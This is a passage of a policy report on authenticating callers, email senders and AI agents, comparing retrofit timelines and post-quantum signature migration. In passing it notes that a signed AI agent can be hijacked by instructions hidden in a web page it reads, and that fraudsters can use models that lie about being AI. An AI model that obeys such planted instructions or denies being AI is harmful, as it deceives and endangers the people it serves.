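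Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that this requirement protects the person who receives an agent's email as well as the agent's user. Complying is hard when an agent has wide access to a company's systems, because its developer may not know in advance whom it will contact.

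In the United States, the FCC ruled in February 2024, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire robocalls, that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls. A business therefore generally needs a person's consent before calling them with such a voice, and must state who is responsible for the call. That August, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI.

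Developers could build disclosure into the AI model itself. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that conversational models always admit to being AI when asked. The restaurant could then find out by asking, whatever number the call came from. But a father who suspects his daughter's voice is a clone would learn little from a "no", because a fraudster can pick a model that lies or speak through voice-cloning software. Even legitimate agents often leave people unsure, since 21 of the 30 agents in the 2025 review had no documented practice of telling users or other people that they were AI.

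### Reasons to expect faster progress

A few companies run many of the agents on their own servers and can start signing by updating their software. Meta's users did not have to do anything when Muse began to sign. Similarly, just two companies, Cloudflare and Akamai, could check signatures for 49% of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested, because they handle traffic to those sites.

Agents and sites also depend less on other companies than phone carriers do. The signature travels inside the web request, and companies that relay the request can pass it on unchanged, whereas older phone links drop call signatures. An operator benefits as soon as one site that used to refuse its agent lets it in, even if no other operator signs. The tipping point in the economic models therefore matters less for agents.

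Users and websites both have a reason to take part. A Google presentation to the IETF, *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), argued that users want agents to do tasks for them and sites want the customers that agents bring. Systems that block abuse currently hinder agents because they treat all automation as suspect.

A small site can also check signatures without a large network's help. The prototype in *terms.txt* does this, publishes the site's terms and issues receipts in about 550 lines of code.

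### Reasons to expect slow progress

Meunier and Major let each operator decide whether to sign its agents' requests, and let each site decide how to treat agents that don't. Signing has a disadvantage for some operators because it makes their agents easier to block. Sites that don't want their pages in training data refuse crawlers such as GPTBot, and a signature would only make the refusal more reliable.

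When an agent runs in the user's own browser, its requests may not pass through any company's servers that could sign them. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services, that some agents will be indistinguishable from the customer. Browser makers could add signing, but users would then have to accept that sites can tell when software is clicking for them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let people build agents without relying on a large developer. Such an agent can still sign its requests, because its owner needs only a domain, not a certificate authority's approval. But a signature from an unknown domain gives a site little reason to trust the agent. A criminal who runs the same model will not sign, or will buy a new domain for each fraud.

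Proving an agent's identity also doesn't settle whether to let it in, a point that *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes about the whole effort to identify agents. A ticket site trying to stop touts may care more about how many tickets an agent tries to buy than about which company runs it.

### The power to decide which agents get in

Signatures should help small operators most. Meunier and Major point out that buying a block of network addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, while an agent on rented cloud machines shares addresses with other users. An agent with a signature could keep its reputation when it moved between machines.

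Whether small operators benefit depends on who decides which signatures count. Cloudflare keeps lists of verified bots and of "signed agents". Its *The age of agents* defines signed agents as those that mostly take direction from an end user, sign their requests and comply with the company's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that operators must apply, meet the policy and generate enough traffic to qualify, and that Cloudflare removes them if their traffic drops. It accepts that this is useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers but calls it gatekeeping for the rest of the web.

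Chen and colleagues found that 27% of sites behind Cloudflare refused a bot named ChatGPT-User, while only 0.9% refused the unknown bot. Across all networks, 88% of the refusals of agents that fetch pages for users came from sites whose published rules for bots did not exclude those agents. Some site owners may not know that their network refuses these agents, although others will have chosen the setting.

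*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026), written for the IETF, describes the wider disagreement over authenticating bots. Critics fear that every bot will eventually have to authenticate, making new bots harder to launch and favouring companies that already have agents. They also worry that finer control over bots will stop people from using accessibility tools or agents to read the web as they like. Supporters reply that sites face an onslaught of automated traffic, and that the current practice of blocking IP addresses also hurts innocent people who share them. Some participants value bots as a check on powerful websites, but the largest bots also belong to powerful companies.

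Identifying AI agents is urgent partly because bots generate so much internet traffic. Cloudflare's chief executive put their share at about 56% in June 2026, according to TechSpot (2026).

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a compromise in which an organisation called an anchor vets bots and gives each one an anonymous credential, using mathematics similar to that behind personhood credentials. The ticket site can tell that a visitor has passed the anchor's vetting, but not which bot it is. The site can still limit how many requests each bot makes, but it can't block one company's agent in particular or link a bot's visits to one another.

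The proposal gives up some protection in exchange. A site can't keep a list of approved agents or check how a particular one behaves, and a bot could collect several credentials if an anchor's vetting is cheap and lax. The power to exclude also moves to the anchors. Rescorla and Barnes would like bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest with few anchors, and a company such as Cloudflare could run one. They describe the design as an early draft that has had little security analysis. TechSpot reports that Cloudflare and browser makers are working on a related plan, in which an anonymous token would show a site that a visitor is welcome.

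### Refusing agents that don't sign

Loosemore recommends "No signature, no entry" when an agent asks a public service to do something with real consequences. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives a reason for such a rule. It argues that an agent should normally be allowed to do whatever its user may do, but that a site can't be expected to honour this if it can't verify the agent and the person behind it. Without verification, the site can't tell an agent acting with its user's permission from a malicious scraper.

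The same principle would make browsing less private. The woman could look up ticket prices without telling anyone who she was, but her agent would have to say whom it was acting for. Anonymous credentials might solve this, and the site could ask for her name only when she buys.

A strict rule against unsigned agents would also mainly block honest ones. Suppose 1,000 agents visit the ticket site, of which 300 sign, 400 give a name without signing, and 300 pose as Chrome. The rule would turn away the 400 that gave a name but admit the 300 posing as Chrome. Some of the 400 would then start to sign, but others would pose as Chrome, as Chen and colleagues' results give them reason to. The rule would improve matters only if signing got agents into more sites than posing as Chrome did.

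Loosemore proposes checking signatures where they exist and also limiting what any visitor can do. A service can cap spending, ask the person to confirm an unusual or irreversible step, send a receipt and let the person undo the action. These limits work even if the site can't tell that software is clicking. They also limit the damage from an agent that has a valid signature and a genuine delegation but that an attacker has hijacked, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. The ticket site could message the woman's phone before charging her, but she would have to be available to answer, which removes part of the reason for using an agent.

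## Estimating how long the next retrofit would take

A ticket site that refused unsigned agents today would mostly turn away honest ones, so a strict rule has to wait until enough agents sign. Phone carriers and mailbox providers have had to wait for the same reason. The table gives the five dates for each earlier retrofit, with the years since the standard in brackets. In the last three rows, an authority stepped in, and the years are counted from then.

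| System | Standard published, or push began | Half of senders signing | Half of receivers checking | Failures blocked | Plateau reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller ID, US | 2018 | 2026, by calls (8) | No figure | Unreached | Unreached |
| DMARC | 2012 | About 2025, popular domains (13) | 2012, by consumer mailboxes (0) | 2025, by Gmail for bulk senders (14) | Unreached |
| HTTPS | About 1995 | 2016, by page loads (21) | From early on, in browsers (0) | 2026, by Chrome (31) | 2020 (25) |
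| DNSSEC | 2005 | Unreached | Unreached | Unreached | Unreached |
| RPKI origin records | 2012 | 2024, by IPv4 routes (12) | Unreached | Unreached | Unreached |
| DMARC, US federal agencies | October 2017 | By July 2018 (under 1) | Not covered | Not covered | No figure |
| RPKI, China | October 2025 | By July 2026 (under 1) | No figure | No figure | Too early |
| Caller ID, France | July 2020 | No figure | No figure | October 2024 (4) | No figure |

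By this report's calculation, the median time from standard to half of senders signing is 13 years for the first five systems, with a range of eight to more than 21 years. DNSSEC hasn't reached half yet, but it has already taken about as long as the slowest of the others, so its final figure can't change the median.

Browser makers and large mailbox providers started checking almost at once, but checking of RPKI and DNSSEC is still below half after 14 and 21 years, so a median would describe neither group. The median time until receivers block whatever fails the check is at least 14 years, because only two systems have reached that stage, after 14 and 31 years. Only HTTPS has clearly reached a plateau, after 25 years, and the median for that stage is also at least 14 years.

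Five cases are a small sample, and adoption isn't measured the same way in all of them. If caller ID is measured by carriers instead of calls, it hasn't reached half, and the median for signing could end up anywhere between 13 and 21 years. Adoption also wasn't entirely voluntary. US carriers were legally required to sign calls, and Google pushed for both HTTPS and DMARC.

The sample also leaves out protocols that never caught on. No major network is known to use BGPsec, and Hallam-Baker counted four email security specifications that had failed to spread. Adding these five makes ten cases, six of which never reached half of senders, so the median time would be undefined. But some protocols spread after being judged failures. In 2019 a contributor to APNIC's blog wrote that all efforts to secure BGP had failed, and five years later RPKI records covered half of IPv4 routes.

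### Three futures

The ranges in the next table are this report's estimates, in years from December 2026. Each estimates the time until half of senders can pass the check and the main receivers refuse, restrict or warn about those that fail. The ranges are judgements based on a handful of cases and have no statistical confidence level.

| Who is verified | Voluntary adoption | Rule set by a few gatekeepers | Legal duty on many small operators |
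|---|---|---|---|
| Known organisations | 10–15 | 2–4 | 4–10 |
| Individuals | Over 15, perhaps never | 3–8 | 5–11 |
| AI agents | 3–8 | 1–3 | 3–7 |

For known organisations, the voluntary range comes from DMARC's recent pace. About a fifth of popular domains ask receivers to act on all failing mail. The strictest class in the Karlsruhe scans grew by roughly 2.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, half of popular domains would ask receivers to act on all failing mail in about 11 years, and half would be in the strictest class in about 13. Rounding outwards gives a range of 10 to 15 years.

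Gmail took 21 months to go from introducing its bulk-sender rules to stepping up rejections, which sets the lower end of the gatekeeper range. The upper end adds two years because domain owners need months of reports before they can safely ask for unauthenticated mail to be rejected. For a legal duty, the lower end is the four years France took to go from passing a law to cutting off calls. Ten years is a realistic upper end, since the United States passed its law in 2019 and, even if the FCC adopted its proposal now, carriers would have until about 2029 to deal with older links.

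Two relatives can agree on a code word tonight, so the ranges for individuals apply only to verifying strangers. World verified about 12 million people in under two years. At that pace it would take well over a century to reach its goal of a billion, but its growth could speed up. No widely used standard for verifying strangers exists yet, so the 13-year median for signing would start at some later date.

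A gatekeeper can't demand a credential that people don't have. EU banks and telecoms companies must accept the digital identity wallet from the end of 2027. If a large platform then tightened its rules at the pace Gmail did, it would be enforcing them in late 2029, so the lower end of the range is three years from now. The upper end is eight years, the time caller ID took to go from a standard to use on half of calls. Both ends assume a state that issues credentials. The legal range adds a year to the range for organisations, because most EU wallets are late.

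Authentication could be added faster for AI agents, because a few companies run many of them and there are no old switches to replace. Cloudflare accepted signatures seven weeks after publishing its proposal. Allowing a year for the IETF to finish the standard, and then Gmail's 21 months, gives about three years at the low end, assuming the large operators all sign soon after the standard is final. Without a rule like Gmail's, the best comparison is ASPA, a type of voluntary routing record, which at its latest pace would cover half of networks in about 2034.

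For a legal duty on agents, the lower end of the range is based on small US carriers with their own networks, which had to start signing calls three and a half years after Congress acted. The upper end is based on the six and a half years it took for half of calls to arrive signed. All three ranges exclude agents that pose as a person's browser, which no signing rule will reach.

### Where AI-written code would save time

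AI agents can now rewrite large programs in days or months, which used to take teams of engineers far longer. This would shorten a retrofit only where writing software is the bottleneck, and in most of these cases it wasn't. A domain owner can publish a basic DMARC record in five minutes, vendors say carriers can install a workaround for older phone links in days, and almost half of the IPv4 blocks without an RPKI record needed minimal technical work to get one.

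Suppose that writing and testing software takes up two years of the 13-year median, and AI cuts that to three months. The retrofit would still take 11 years and three months, about 13% less. Even if software took up four of the 13 years, the retrofit would take more than nine.

The savings would be largest for operators that lack software. These include small phone carriers, which few vendors served, and the mailing lists and forwarders that will need updates for DKIM2. AI could also read a company's DMARC reports and work out which outside firms send mail in its name, but it couldn't find a firm that sends tax forms once a year until the forms go out.

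Some waiting is built into the protocols. Resolvers that learn a new DNSSEC root key automatically must watch it for at least 30 days before trusting it (Huston 2026, *Rolling the Root Key*). Old telephone switches are a harder limit because carriers have to replace them. AI doesn't help when a domain owner sees no reason to sign or a carrier earns money from robocalls.

### Replacing the signatures themselves

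AI has also made the retrofit bigger. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

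Until now, replacing signatures seemed less urgent than replacing encryption. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, but gains nothing by forging the signature on a phone call that ended years ago. Huston used this reasoning to argue that most DNSSEC keys, which last a year or two at most, did not yet need replacing. The argument is weaker if the threat comes from better mathematics, because such an attack could run on existing computers.

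Signatures are also harder to replace than encryption in all nine protocols reviewed in *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (Mallick, Kundu and Kompella, 2026). The main obstacle is size. A signature made with ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, according to *Do Communications Protocols Need More Compact Post-Quantum Signatures?* (Deakin, 2026). The elliptic-curve signatures now used on phone calls take 64 bytes.

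#### DNSSEC

DNS answers usually travel in one packet, and the practical limit is about 1,232 bytes, according to an IETF draft by Sheth and colleagues. Even the smallest ML-DSA signature is almost twice that size, so the resolver has to ask again over TCP, which is slower. *Implementing and Evaluating Post-Quantum DNSSEC in CoreDNS* (2025) tested several post-quantum schemes on working DNS software, and every one exceeded the limit.

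Verisign, which runs .com, is working on a way to sign one summary that covers many records, so that most answers need only a short proof. In October 2026, Kaizer, Harvey and colleagues applied the method to ML-DSA in *Module-Lattice-Based Signatures with Merkle Tree Ladders (ML-DSA-MTL) for DNSSEC*. Verisign's *Preparing DNSSEC for the Post-Quantum Era* recommends pairing an efficient algorithm for everyday use with a conservative fallback, but does not yet suggest an everyday algorithm.

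Replacing the root key took 27 months, from the new key's publication in July 2024 to the switch in October 2026, even though the algorithm stayed the same. Huston's test in April 2026 suggested that under 20% of users behind resolvers that check signatures were ready, while the resolvers' own reports had put readiness at up to 90% a year earlier. The low figure was probably wrong, since Huston doubted the test and the switch went as planned. But nobody had a reliable count beforehand, and changing the algorithm would be riskier.

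NIST is assessing nine other signature schemes, several of which have signatures small enough to fit in a DNS packet. NIST made its first choices in 2022 and took two years to turn them into standards. If it chose a compact scheme in 2027, another two years for standardization and then 27 months for the root key would put a post-quantum root in late 2031 at the earliest, by this report's estimate. Using ML-DSA now would avoid part of the wait, but many more answers would have to be sent over TCP.

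#### Phone calls and email

Carriers send the call token as text, which makes it a third longer, so the smallest ML-DSA signature would add about 3,200 characters to each call's set-up message. Deakin (2026) warns that this could cause trouble in equipment all along the route. Work has barely begun, and in March 2026 Deakin was asking the industry group behind SHAKEN to consider a formal study. The present system reached its first deadline three years after its standard was set, and half of calls after eight. If carriers moved no faster this time, a post-quantum standard in 2029 would, by this report's estimate, mean a first deadline in about 2032 and half of calls covered in about 2037.

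Email has more room, because a message can easily carry a few extra kilobytes. A DKIM2 message that went through four servers would carry four ML-DSA signatures, about 13,000 characters in all. The public key is harder to fit because it is stored in the DNS. An ML-DSA key is about 1,750 characters as text, again too long for one packet, though servers can fetch it over TCP. The third revision of the DKIM2 key-record draft already adds an ML-DSA key type, according to Suped's *IETF publishes first working group draft for DKIM2 DNS records*.

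#### Doubts about the replacements

The new algorithms have a shorter track record than the old ones. In the same week as the joint statement, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The research found no practical break in ML-DSA, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in it over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more serious attack, found with an AI model that July, which significantly weakens HAWK, one of the nine compact candidates. The most conservative standard, SLH-DSA, depends on none of this mathematics, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long.

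Operators may therefore have to change algorithms more than once. Google's 102-day notice to website owners suggests that browsers can manage this, but DNSSEC and call signing can't change nearly that fast.

#### Official deadlines

| Who must move | Date |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new equipment for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| US agencies' most important systems, for exchanging encryption keys | End of 2030 |
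| Federal contractors, under a rule still to be proposed | End of 2030 |
| US agencies' most important systems, for digital signatures | End of 2031 |

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, sets the last three dates. The federal deadline for signatures is 2031, a year later than the 2030 deadline press reports often give. A NIST draft would discourage the older algorithms from 2030 and retire them by 2035. None of these dates binds phone carriers or ordinary domain owners, so most of the systems in this comparison have no post-quantum deadline.

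The effect on the three futures depends on which algorithms the companies broke. Call tokens use ECDSA P-256, the same type of key that Google is making certificate authorities abandon. If forging these signatures became practical, they would prove nothing and carriers would have to start again. To allow for that, this report adds three years to the top of the legal range for organisations, making it 4 to 13 years. Three years is the time from the first call-signing standard to its first deadline. The gatekeeper ranges for email and agents don't change, because a few large companies can switch algorithms by updating their own software.

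Migrating to post-quantum signatures could also speed up part of the phone retrofit. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Its advice is for military and intelligence networks, but a rural carrier choosing a new switch has the same problem. If the carrier has to replace its equipment for post-quantum signatures anyway, it can also remove the older links that drop call signatures.
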